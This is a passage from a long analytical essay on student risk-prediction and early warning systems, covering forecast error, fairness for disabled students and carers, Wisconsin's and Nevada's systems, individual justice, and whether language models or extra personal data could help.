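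School forecasts seem to be much more accurate than those in the Challenge. The Absence Forecast, for example, was right for 88–92% of pupils. A very rough calculation puts this on the Challenge's scale. If 20% of pupils become chronically absent, predicting a 20% chance for every pupil gives a mean squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Yes/no forecasts that are wrong 10% of the time have a mean squared error of 0.10, which makes R² about 0.38. That is twice the Challenge's best score for grades, 0.19, so it would be a mistake to quote that score as the accuracy to expect from a school's warning system.

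A shorter horizon mainly helps with events like the death of Bella's father, because they have less time to happen. If 5% of families have a serious upheaval each year, about 26% will have at least one in six years, but only about 1.3% will in three months.

Shortening the forecast helps much less with facts that already exist but aren't in the data. Student A's parent is ill now, and forecasting ten weeks ahead instead of six years doesn't add the illness to the record.

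The illness may still affect the forecast indirectly, because it has already lowered Student A's attendance. This is probably part of why short-range forecasts work. A short-range forecast can be accurate without data on why a student is missing classes, as long as the cause will still be there next month. We should expect it to do badly when a student's circumstances have just changed. A student who has just recovered from glandular fever still has the attendance record of a sick student, and a student whose mother received a cancer diagnosis yesterday still has the record of a student with no problems.

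### Good averages and large individual errors

Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 students, and 40 of the 1,000 have serious circumstances that aren't in the record. The model could be wrong about 20 of these 40 students and 80 of the other 960. It would then be right about 50% of the students with serious circumstances and 92% of the rest, and the university would still report an accuracy of 90%.

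Correcting the model's predictions for all 40 would raise its overall accuracy only to 92%. Training also favours common cases, because the software usually selects the formula with the smallest total error, and a few unusual students add little to that total.

The Challenge had a pattern of this kind. In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, a commentary on the results, Garip (2020) points out that the predictions were accurate for most people but consistently off for some families, whichever method the team used. She asks whether the surveys missed things essential to those families.

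They may have been, but the pattern also has a statistical explanation. Salganik and colleagues found that the hardest children to predict tended to be those with unusually high or low grades. When features are only weakly related to an outcome, good forecasts stay close to the average, so they are far off for anyone with an extreme result. An extreme result doesn't mean that a child's life was unusual, and a child with leukaemia who got average grades would have been easy to predict.

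Individual mistakes by student models fit either explanation. *Predicting Student Dropout Risk With A Dual-Modal Abrupt Behavioral Changes Approach* (2025) describes some cases its model got wrong. In one, the model predicted that a student would drop out, possibly because of frequent absences and low, fluctuating grades, but the student didn't. In another, a student's grades fell after a series of absences, but the model had too little information and failed to predict the dropout.

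### Errors for disabled students and carers

A university could check whether a model does worse for disabled students by comparing two error rates for them and for other students. One is the share of students who would have passed but got a flag, and the other is the share who failed without getting one.

There is some evidence that such differences exist. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) cites a 2022 review by Baker and Hawn, which found that educational algorithms perform unequally across several kinds of groups, including groups defined by disability. The review also notes that many biases remain unknown because nobody has studied them.

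The Open University data allows a limited check. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) compares students who had declared a disability with those who hadn't. The observed gap between the groups was −0.025 on the study's scale, and the gap in the model's predictions was −0.024. When the researchers removed the average difference between the groups from the model, the gap in its predictions almost disappeared, but its prediction error was more than eight times as large.

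This is good news about the group average, but it doesn't show how large the errors are for individual disabled students. Suppose that half of a university's disabled students have a 10% risk of failing, and the other half, whose conditions have recently got worse, have a 50% risk. A model that gives them all a 30% risk gets the average right but is off by 20 percentage points for every student. The comparison also treats disabled students as non-disabled if they haven't declared their disability.

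Adjusting the scores group by group has had mixed results. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on an early warning model, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Before any adjustment, international students consistently got the highest predicted success rates, so one who was struggling could easily be missed. The adjustments moved false alarms and missed cases from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and small, marginalized groups remained poorly served. This is what one would expect if the data lacks a relevant fact. Lowering the threshold for a whole group flags more students who need help, but also more who don't, because the model still can't tell them apart.

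Carers are harder to study because the Open University data doesn't identify them. A researcher could try linking the young carers in England's school census to a model's forecasts, but small numbers would make the model's error rate for carers hard to estimate. If a university knew of 40 carers and its model was wrong about 20 of them, the true error rate for carers could plausibly be between about 35% and 65%.

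## Predicting a result and judging its cause

Suppose Students A and B each had a 68% risk of failing the module, and both fail. The forecast was equally good for both, but if the university then withdraws both from the course, it may still make a serious mistake about Student A, who fell behind while looking after a sick parent.

A university that acts on a risk score usually needs to answer four questions, and the score is only an answer to the first.

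| Question | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | 68% risk of failing | 68% risk of failing |
| Why? | Caring for a parent leaves little time to study | Has lost interest in the course |
| What would help? | Later deadlines, recorded lectures | Perhaps a different course |
| Should the student bear a penalty for late work? | Probably not | Probably, unless there is more to the story |

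Knowing the cause isn't enough to decide what would help. The university can't cure Student A's parent, and recorded lectures might also help a student with a long commute. An excuse doesn't settle every academic decision either. It would be fair to cancel Student A's late penalties, but if Student A hasn't learned the statistics, a pass would be misleading and a later exam would be better.

Better forecasts wouldn't solve this problem. Imagine 100 students with this record, 68 of whom will fail, including 20 who will fail because of illness or caring responsibilities. A perfect model would pick out exactly those 68. If the university withdrew them all, perhaps 20 of those decisions would be bad even though every forecast was correct.

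### Choosing help from a forecast

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why an accurate forecast may be a poor guide to what would help. It illustrates the model's four parts with a college that wants more first-year students to return for a second year.

- States are facts about a student that affect the outcome but that the college can't see directly, such as whether a job leaves too little time to study or whether the student has grasped calculus.
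- The outcome is whether the student returns.
- Measurements are what the college can find out, such as the result of a calculus test or midterm grades. It can make only a limited number of them.
- Actions change a state, at a cost. Financial aid can free up time, and tutoring can teach calculus.

A measurement's prediction value depends on how accurate the best forecast based on it is. Its action value is the improvement that the college can achieve by acting on it, minus the cost:

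action value = E[u(Y after the best action)] − E[u(Y)] − E[cost of the action]

Here Y is the outcome, u(Y) is how much the college values it, and E is again an average over students. The "best action" is the one that makes sense given what the college has measured. Midterm grades may have a high prediction value because time, calculus and family background all affect them, but a low grade doesn't show whether the student needs money or a tutor.

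In the simplest version of the model, a student returns only if they have both enough time and enough calculus. Suppose each is missing for a quarter of students, independently of the other. Out of 16 typical students, 9 have both, 3 lack only time, 3 lack only calculus, and 1 lacks both. The college can fix one problem per student. Count each extra student who returns as worth 1, and suppose that helping a student costs 0.4. (The paper leaves the cost open.)

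| What the college knows about each student | Correct forecasts out of 16 | Students helped | Extra students who return | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they will leave | 16 | 7 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Whether they lack time | 13 | 4 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Whether they have time but lack calculus | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |

With a perfect forecast, the college knows which 7 students will leave but not what each of them needs. If it tutors all 7, only the 3 who lack just calculus will stay, and giving all 7 financial aid would keep no more than 3. A college that knows only who has time but lacks calculus makes the worst forecasts in the table, but it doesn't tutor students who would leave anyway. If helping a student costs more than 3/7 (about 0.43) of the value of keeping one, the college with the perfect forecast would do best to help nobody.

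Liu and her co-authors prove a general version of this for outcomes and states that are either good or bad. Perfect knowledge of the outcome is the best single measurement only if one action would work for everyone, whatever their states. If the best action works for only some of the students heading for failure, the college can get the same gains for less money with a measurement that picks out just those students. With some exceptions, the same is true when the college combines a forecast with other measurements.

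The result is less damaging to early warning systems than it may seem, because the better measurement in the proof can be any yes/no fact about the states, even one a college couldn't find out in practice. One realistic example in the paper is receipt of a Pell grant, a federal grant that indicates both financial need and good academic standing. Forecasts made from existing data are also cheap. In the example above, an adviser could use a forecast to choose which 7 of the 16 students to call. If the adviser learned from the calls what each student lacked, the college could give 6 of them the right help and keep all 6, for a net benefit of 3.6 minus the cost of 7 calls. Without the forecast, it would need 16 calls to do the same.

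Liu and colleagues quote an education researcher who said, "You don't improve things by predicting them better." The claim is too strong if the forecast leads to a conversation, but about right if it leads straight to a standard email.

### Wisconsin's early warning system

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system estimated the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including attendance, test scores, disciplinary incidents and family income, and gave each pupil a low, moderate or high risk label. The department recommended, but didn't require, that schools look first at the high-risk pupils. High-school counsellors were the main users and looked at the labels when new pupils arrived in ninth grade.

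*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses data on about 215,000 eighth-graders, including whether they later graduated on time. The students' risk labels predicted on-time graduation well. Nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk.

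A less obvious problem was that the scores understated pupils' chances of graduating by different amounts for different groups. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A school that worked through the list from the lowest score would therefore reach the White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. Similarly, disabled pupils' scores were more accurate than other pupils', which put disabled pupils further down the list.

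High-risk pupils were already less likely to graduate than moderate-risk pupils, so comparing the two groups isn't enough to show whether the labels improved graduation. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system added a margin, about 0.03 for most pupils, to each pupil's estimated chance of graduating, and gave a high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. With a 0.03 margin, a pupil with an estimate of 0.754 got a high-risk label, while one with 0.756 got a moderate-risk label.

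Pupils just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise much the same, so which label they get is almost a matter of luck. The researchers took pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off and fitted a line on each side to show how the graduation rate changed with the score. The gap between the two lines at the cut-off is the estimated effect of the label. This works only if nothing else changes abruptly at that point. The researchers found no sign that scores bunched on one side, and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

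Getting a high-risk label instead of a moderate-risk one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the result is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a large benefit. Getting a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised the rate by an estimated 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1). The dataset was huge, but only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the first comparison, and 2,746 in the second.

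*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the Wisconsin study as suggesting "weak or null effects" and contrasts it with a trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University that raised graduation by 7 points. But the Wisconsin estimate, a gain of 5 points, isn't small. It is roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that the system didn't work.

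The study also measures the effect of a label, not of any particular kind of help. A high-risk label might lead to counselling, tutoring or nothing, depending on the school. Suppose one in five pupils with this label got a tutor who raised their chance of graduating by 24 points, and the rest got nothing. The average effect would be 4.8 points, the same as if every pupil got help worth 4.8 points. Schools would need more tutors in the first case and better help in the second, but the average doesn't show which case applies. If pupils with moderate-risk labels got help too, the comparison would understate what the help achieved.

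Login data shows that about two-thirds of districts opened the system at least once a year, and the main analysis includes only those districts. This rules out the simplest explanation for a weak result, that nobody looked, but the login data doesn't show what anyone did next. The estimate is also for pupils near the cut-off, with scores around 0.755, and may not apply to a pupil with a score of 0.3.

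An earlier trial, which Perdomo and colleagues describe, randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to use an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or the share of pupils with low grades. The schools had found it hard to adopt.

Perdomo and his co-authors also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as spending and average test scores. Of the 11% of pupils ranked most at risk by each model, 61% graduated on time in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. If help raised every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group. This argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups,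 which the study doesn't test. That seems a reasonable assumption for help that goes to a whole school, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that covers technology, that predictions for whole schools or districts would be "much more actionable".

The drawback is that everyone in a district gets the same score. About 10% of the pupils in the test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating under the full model but were outside the group that the school-based model would prioritize. A ranking of schools may be good enough for dividing money between them, but it would be useless for deciding what to do about Students A and B, because it would give them and all their classmates the same score.

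### How Nevada counts at-risk pupils

Nevada uses a forecast for individual pupils to decide how much money their schools get. According to WestEd (2025), a research organization, it was the first American state to use a machine-learning measure of pupils' needs in its funding formula. The formula pays extra for pupils who are "at risk", whom the state previously counted by their eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches.

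The new measure is the GRAD score, from the software company Infinite Campus. Education Week's *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (2024) reports that it combines 75 factors, including test scores, household size, behavior infractions, and how often pupils and parents log in to check grades. Scores run from 50 to 150, and a low score means a low chance of graduating. Pupils with a score of 72 or below, roughly the lowest fifth, qualify for the extra money, according to the news site The Nevada Independent.

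The Nevada Department of Education gives these figures for the change:

| | Fiscal year 2022 (lunch eligibility) | Fiscal year 2024 (GRAD score) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils funded as at risk | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money per pupil | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The number of pupils fell by almost three-quarters, while the total budget more than tripled. This doesn't mean that fewer pupils needed help. The Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding* explains that the law defines an at-risk pupil as one in the fifth of pupils "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate". The number therefore can't go much above a fifth of all pupils, however many are struggling. The figure of 63,325 is lower still because it leaves out pupils who already bring in more money as English learners or through special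 education. With those pupils included, the score identified 97,395 in 2023–24, according to another department table.

The state defends the score partly on the grounds that it fits the legal definition, which is about graduating, not family income. The department also says the data updates in real time, although it concedes that the method "lacks transparency". WestEd calls the score a "more precise, targeted approach" that still agrees closely with traditional measures of need. These arguments have some merit, because lunch eligibility treats a child from a poor family who gets top marks as at risk and misses a child from a richer family who is failing everything. An extra $3,137 might also pay for a substantial amount of tutoring, which $243 would not.

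The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now (2024) told a state funding commission that officials had chosen how many pupils they wanted to serve and then worked backwards to the cut-off. Any institution with a limited budget has to do something like this, and Nevada law refers to a fifth of pupils. The criticism is more convincing against the claim that the state is "fully funding" its at-risk pupils, since the state can make that true by choosing a lower cut-off.

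The group also objects, in *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE*, that pupils lose eligibility when they start to do better. According to the department, 16,984 pupils lost at-risk status between 2022 and 2023 because their scores rose, and 19,055 gained it because theirs fell. These figures don't show how many of the 16,984 improved because of extra help. But some pupils may be coping only because they have a tutor, and a forecast that they will graduate is a poor reason to take the tutor away.

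The pupils who are least likely to graduate may not be those who would benefit most from help. Suppose that one pupil has a 40% chance of graduating and no available help would change it, while another has a 70% chance that tutoring would raise to 95%. The score gives the first pupil priority, but the money would do more good for the second. WestEd found that maths and English results improved overall in schools that used the money for extra support, but that gains for at-risk pupils were smaller. The schools could have offered the wrong help, these pupils could be harder to help, or both.

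The GRAD score uses some information about circumstances. The department's list of inputs includes absence codes, so the score may be able to separate illness from truancy. The list also includes homelessness and foster care, but not caring for a relative. A young carer with good marks could therefore bring the school no extra money. That would be a loss but not a punishment, because the score determines the school's funding, not whether the pupil may stay.

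### Individual justice

A penalty requires a judgement about responsibility. Luck egalitarianism is one theory that might guide it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes this as the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of bad luck, but may have to bear the foreseeable results of their own free choices. The parent's illness is bad luck for Student A, while Student B's loss of interest looks more like a choice.

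But Student A also chose to look after the parent, and critics of the theory argue that some free choices, such as giving up a well-paid career to help others, shouldn't leave people much worse off. Student B may have lost interest because of depression. Somebody has to find out about these circumstances and decide how much they matter.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, has argued that this has to be a person. His 2019 paper explains the idea of "individual justice", and in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) he argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Taken together, the two papers suggest an argument of roughly this form:

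1. Individual justice requires us to assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, and not on generalizations about others who resemble them.
2. A model treats everyone with the same feature values alike, and bases its result on what happened to earlier people with similar features.
3. Adding features makes the groups smaller, but the model still generalizes about everyone in a group.
4. A person can consider facts that the model doesn't receive, and can reason about mitigating circumstances in ways that the model can't.
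5. Individual justice therefore needs human judgement.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute, since two students with identical data always get the same score. Binns traces the first to Aristotle's remark that some matters can't be settled rightly in general terms, and German lawyers call the idea *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

One objection is that people generalize too. A tutor who hears that Student A's parent is ill will conclude that caring for the parent probably caused the missed classes, because the tutor knows that caring for someone takes time. Without any generalizations, the tutor would have no reason to think the illness was more relevant than the color of Student A's coat. If individual justice forbids all generalizing, it rules out human judgement as well.

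I think this refutes the strict version of the first premise, but not a weaker version. A model can use only the features that someone chose in advance, whereas a tutor can decide that a fact matters after hearing it. If caring responsibilities were the only relevant fact, the university could add a field for them and automatically cancel the late penalties of anyone who ticked it. The case for human judgement is stronger when the relevant facts are too varied to list, as they were for the families in the Fragile Families Challenge. For something common and simple, such as a week of flu, a rule that gives everyone an extra week might work just as well.

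Another objection is that discretion leads people to treat like cases differently. Suppose a university assigns tutors at random, and one tutor excuses 80% of carers' late essays while another excuses 40%. Out of every 100 carers, the first tutor would excuse about 40 whom the second would not. Whether those students are penalised depends on which tutor they get, not on their circumstances. A fixed rule or a model would at least be consistent.

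Binns points out that we can't judge consistency until we say which similarities count. Students A and B have the same attendance but different reasons for it, so a university that excuses only one of them may still be consistent. This is a good reason to treat a carer differently from a student who has lost interest, but it doesn't help when tutors disagree about two carers in the same position. Written guidance and a second opinion could reduce such disagreements, though the more strictly tutors have to follow the guidance, the more their decisions will resemble those of a fixed rule.

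The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects the idea that people have a right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he found each possible justification for one inadequate and proposes instead a right to better decisions, whether made by people or machines. That standard is sensible for forecasts, because a university can count the errors that people and machines make. Solove and Matsumi (2024), who share Binns's worry that automated decisions leave out too much that can't be quantified, also warn that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Huq's standard is harder to apply to penalties, because the university would need to know which students deserved one, and a record of who passed and who failed doesn't include that information.

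Even a university with excellent reviewers could distribute their attention unfairly. Binns raises the problem that using human judgement unevenly can make individual justice unequal. Student A might email a tutor, explain that they care for a parent, and get a sympathetic hearing. Another carer with the same record but less confidence or time might get only the automatic warning.

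## Whether adding personal circumstances to the dataset would help

The obvious remedy for a record that leaves out illness, disability and caring is to collect that information. If Student A had ticked a box marked "caring for a relative", Students A and B would no longer look identical, and a model could learn how often past carers failed. In the glandular fever example, one extra fact cut the number of mistakes from 40 to 22.

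Some researchers want data on students' personal circumstances. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* says that developers often leave family support out of their models because nobody collects data on it. *Predicting Student Dropout Risk With A Dual-Modal Abrupt Behavioral Changes Approach* attributes some of its model's mistakes to incomplete behavioral data and suggests adding psychological data.

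Attendance is also a poor substitute for health data. *School absence and mental health service referral* (2026) links school and health records for 47,926 young people aged 11 to 15. Girls who missed more than 10% of sessions had 2.77 times the odds of a referral to specialist mental health services in the following year, and boys had 1.58 times the odds. The researchers thought the 10% threshold balanced missed cases and false alarms well, but it identified only 40.5% of the young people who were later referred.

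### What extra fields have added so far

The best-known test of adding fields used demographic ones. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) trained models on first-term records from a large American public university to predict which students would not return the following autumn. One version used 58 features, including school grades and first-term marks. The other left out four of them: gender, underrepresented minority status, being the first in the family to go to college, and high financial need.

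| | Online students | Residential students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the four fields | 75.6% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy with them | 75.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody drops out | 59.3% | 83.1% |
| Share of dropouts found, with the four fields | 67.3% | 54.1% |

Adding the four fields made no statistically significant difference. On their own, they were almost useless for predicting dropout at this university, so they had little to add.

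This is only weak evidence about whether data on illness or caring responsibilities would help. A field such as "first in the family to go to college" puts about a third of residential students in one group and doesn't show what is happening to any of them this term. Yu and colleagues also found that most of the residential students who dropped out had been rated low risk, and they suspect that universities are overlooking important facts about students' situations.

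The extra fields changed the order of the risk list. Among 6,939 online students, those with low financial need moved up by an average of about 105 places and those with high need moved down by 60, even though high-need students were more likely to drop out (45.8% against 40.5%). The researchers count this as a slight gain in fairness, because the model gave disadvantaged students lower risk scores than before. That is reasonable if a high score stigmatizes students, but if advisers phone the students at the top of the list first, poorer students wait longer for a call.

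Asking students about themselves has helped more, at least in Denmark. In *Predicting University Dropouts*, Epper, Ibsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed first-year students at Aarhus University in 2013 and followed them for eight years. Of the 616 who took part, 28.9% left their degree program without finishing it. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen student who drops out than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

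| Information used | AUC for leaving the program |
|---|---|
| University records | 0.67 |
| Records and family background, including money | 0.67 |
| Records, expectations and motivation | 0.73 |
| Everything in the survey | 0.75 |

Two of the most useful questions were how certain students were of finishing a degree at Aarhus and how motivated they were, each on a five-point scale. A university could ask both in under a minute.

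The survey improved some predictions, but the gain was fairly narrow. Its questions about expectations and motivation brought no statistically significant improvement over the records alone in predicting who would leave the university altogether. Epper and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which surveys did little to improve predictions of grades. Only 22% of the students they invited completed the survey, which took about an hour, and those who did were less likely to drop out than the rest. These students were also answering researchers. If a low motivation score led to a meeting with a tutor, some students would soon start overstating their motivation to avoid one.

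The survey covered parents' education, money, height and weight, but the paper describes no questions about illness, disability or caring for someone. It suggests that low motivation may partly reflect unmeasured problems such as lack of time, financial stress or a demanding job. If so, Student A, exhausted by caring for a parent, might give the same answer about motivation as Student B. The forecast could become more accurate for both students without helping the university tell them apart.

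### Why a box for each circumstance may disappoint

Serious circumstances come in many kinds, and most are rare. Suppose that 1% of students have a certain illness, and that it raises their risk of failing from 20% to 50%. Adding a field for the illness would make forecasts for these students much better, but the average squared error over all students would fall only from 0.1618 to 0.1609. The model would also have few cases to learn from. About 20 of 2,000 past students would have had the illness, and the failure rate among them could be 30% or 70% by chance. A university could add dozens of such fields, but the interviews with families in the Fragile Families Challenge produced no short list of what to ask.

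A yes/no field also doesn't show how serious a problem is or when it happened, as with the student with Crohn's disease. The university could ask students again every month and have them rate the severity. But the students it most needs to hear from may be too ill or too busy to reply, and if it treats no reply as "no change", the data will be wrong for them.

More detail could also lead a model to predict worse results for disabled students. The earlier made-up formula gave Student A a 68% risk of failing. If disabled students had failed more often in the past and the software gave disability a weight of 0.3, a disabled student with the same record would get 74%. The higher failure rate might date from years when lecturers didn't caption their videos, so the university's failings would count against a new student. The extra six points could be useful if they brought forward an offer of help,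 but unfair if they led an adviser to steer the student towards an easier course. *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* makes a similar point about demographic fields in admissions, where they could easily reproduce old biases.

The weight could also be negative if the students who declared a disability had done well because of the help they got. The model would then move the next disabled student down the list, even if that help no longer existed.

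Adding personal circumstances also creates legal problems for the university and personal risks for students. Data protection law in the EU and the UK treats health data as a special category, which an institution may use only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent. In *New Vistas on Responsible Learning Analytics*, Cerratto Pargman, McGrath and colleagues (2023) write that analytics is likely to do the most good with complete data, which a university is unlikely to get if it asks for explicit consent. The students who refuse may be those who most want to hide their conditions. If a student does consent, a tutor who has seen "bipolar disorder" on a dashboard can't forget it when writing that student's reference.

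The South London study linked existing health records instead of asking anyone to fill in a form. Researchers can study averages this way without any teacher learning a pupil's medical history, but an early warning system is meant to pick out particular pupils. Health records also depend on who gets a diagnosis. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025) reports that its models did worse for girls and for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children, and notes that these groups already have more difficulty getting mental health care. If that means fewer diagnoses, a model trained on diagnoses will tend to treat some of these children as healthy.

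A university can collect data on personal circumstances without using it in the score. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023), Baker and colleagues weigh the arguments about demographic fields and conclude that these do more for fairness when developers use them to check a model than when they use them as features. The same approach would suit data on caring and disability. An analyst could check whether the model misses carers more often than it misses other students, without changing any carer's score. Students would still have to disclose their circumstances, but fewer people would need to see the data.

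For common and simple circumstances, a tick box can also be useful without any prediction. A student who ticks "carer" could automatically get an email about recorded lectures and flexible deadlines. This would cost little, and it wouldn't depend on whether data about caring improved a model's AUC.

### Predicting education from childhood essays

Students who write freely can mention circumstances that no form asks about. Some dropout models already use text. *SentiDrop* (2025) adds a measure of the sentiment in students' written comments to data on their background and behavior, and claims better predictions than existing models. But sentiment is a crude summary of what a student writes. "I'm miserable, my mum is in hospital" and "I'm miserable, this course is pointless" might get similar scores.

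*Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) is a more ambitious test, using data from a study of people born in Britain in a single week of 1958. At age 11, the children wrote essays of about 250 words imagining being 25. A language model turned each essay into a list of 1,536 numbers meant to capture its meaning, and other software added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability, sentiment and spelling. A combination of standard prediction methods then used both sets of measures to predict cognitive ability, behavior and the highest level of education each person had reached by age 33.

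Wolfram compared the essays with teacher assessments and genetic scores. The 22 teacher assessments, made when the children were 11, covered things like general knowledge, number work and behavior. Each of the 33 genetic scores adds up the small effects of many DNA variants. The results are in R-squared, the measure used in the Fragile Families Challenge.

| What the models predicted | Essays | Teachers | Genetic scores |
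|---|---|---|---|
| Highest education by age 33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| General cognitive ability at 11 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Motivation at school | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Internalizing behavior, such as anxiety and withdrawal | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

For education, the three sources together reached 0.38, about twice the best score for grades in the Challenge. That comparison is rough because the outcomes and the people were different. But Wolfram also built a model from facts about the children's families, similar to the simple one in the Challenge, and it scored only 0.18 or 0.19. This suggests that much of the improvement came from better data. With essays, teachers' assessments and genes, the model could avoid some of the error that no method could remove using family facts alone.

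The essays predicted cognitive ability well but were almost useless for predicting anxiety and withdrawal, so the model's predictions probably depended mostly on how well a child wrote, rather than on what the essay revealed about the child's circumstances. A girl who fought with her mother every night could have written a fluent essay about becoming a vet. Teachers, who saw the children every day, predicted anxiety and withdrawal somewhat better, though not well.

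The study has other limits, most of which Wolfram acknowledges. British children born in 1958 may have had very different school careers from today's pupils. The combined models used data from 3,399 people, less than a fifth of the original cohort, and the people with missing data may differ from the rest. A check on 1,618 people with complete data gave similar but more variable results. The study doesn't explain why the essays predicted education. The children also had no reason to tailor their essays to a model, as students would if their places depended on a model's predictions.

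### Letting a language model ask the questions

Wolfram's model could use only what a child had written. A language model that can hold a conversation could ask Student A why attendance fell in week six and, if told about the parent's illness, ask how many hours the caring takes and whether a relative could help. Nobody would need to think of these questions in advance, so the inputs would no longer be fixed. The next section covers a theorem about the difference between fixed and tailored inputs.

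Such a model could use anything students know and are willing to write down, but not what they hide or what hasn't happened yet. Two students who gave the same answers would still look identical, but students with different reasons for the same attendance would usually answer differently.

Better information wouldn't immediately improve risk scores, because a university that has never collected students' accounts has no past cases showing how often students with a sick parent fail. The language model could guess, but nobody could check its calibration until the university had a year or two of accounts and results. An account is more immediately useful for choosing what help to offer. Knowing what a student lacks can help more than a perfect forecast, as in the example of the college that could offer either tutoring or financial aid.

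The practical case for having a language model ask students about their circumstances rests largely on staff time. Suppose a university has 4,000 flagged students and six engagement officers. If a proper conversation takes half an hour, talking to everyone would take 2,000 hours. If each officer could spend 30 hours a week on this, the last student would get a call after about 11 weeks, when the term might be over. A language model could talk to all 4,000 on the first evening, and it could talk to a student who is a carer at two in the morning. Some students might also find it easier to type something embarrassing to a machine than to say it to a tutor who will mark their work.

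A model might also be more consistent than a group of busy people. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) trained language models to find seven qualities, such as leadership and perseverance, in 150-word application essays. Admissions officers who rated the same essays often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.28, where 1 is perfect. The models' scores correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.60 on average. The trained models could score each essay at almost no extra cost, and the researchers applied them to more than 300,000.

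Those scores predicted graduation poorly, with an AUC of about 0.56 to 0.58. A model trained directly on the text to predict graduation reached only 0.626. An interview might do better, since a short essay about a hobby isn't an account of a student's difficulties. Verification is also a problem, because the models in Lira and colleagues' study assessed whether an essay described leadership without checking that the applicant had led anyone.

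False claims about personal circumstances matter more when students can gain more by lying. Suppose that 20 of 100 students with late work are carers, and all 20 say so. If the only reward is a phone call, perhaps 8 of the other 80 will also claim to be carers, and 29% of the claims will be false. If the reward is a cancelled penalty, 32 of the 80 might claim it, and 62% will be false. The model could require a doctor's letter, but someone would still have to decide which letters to trust. Students can fool tutors too, but a tutor who has taught a student for a year can draw on more than one conversation.

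Students also have to trust the system enough to be honest. Those who think a tutor breaches their trust by judging them on their VLE clicks may not want to describe a parent's cancer to software that keeps a transcript. They would need to know who can read the transcript, how long the university keeps it and whether it affects their risk score. They might answer more frankly if the university promised that only the wellbeing team would see it, but then the course team, which decides on late penalties, would know no more than before.

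The model may also have no authority to act. If it can't grant an extension, Student A has to explain everything again to somebody who can, even though they may reasonably have assumed that telling the university once was enough. A student who mentions suicidal thoughts at two in the morning needs a person on call. The university could let the model grant small requests itself, such as a 48-hour extension without evidence, but an ordinary web form would do that just as well.

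## When one fact should outweigh the score

A tutor might learn that Student A is caring for a sick parent. This is outside information, which means relevant information that a person can find out but the model doesn't receive. The tutor might then want to override the score, which means departing from its recommendation. Psychologists have argued for decades about when overriding a score improves a decision, and their best-known example is about a professor who likes the cinema.

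### Professor Glotz's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which Recht (2025) retells in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A table of past behavior shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimated chance that he will go from 90% to almost zero, even though the table is accurate about his habits.

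This is clear without a study of professors with broken legs. The fact would also be hard to build into the table, because most people break a leg at most once, which leaves few Fridays with a broken leg to count.

Most of Meehl's evidence favoured mechanical methods, such as formulas, over expert judgement, and he didn't mean the example as a general defence of experts. Later research has mostly agreed with him. Recht describes a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between the two. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the two were within about five percentage points of each other in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

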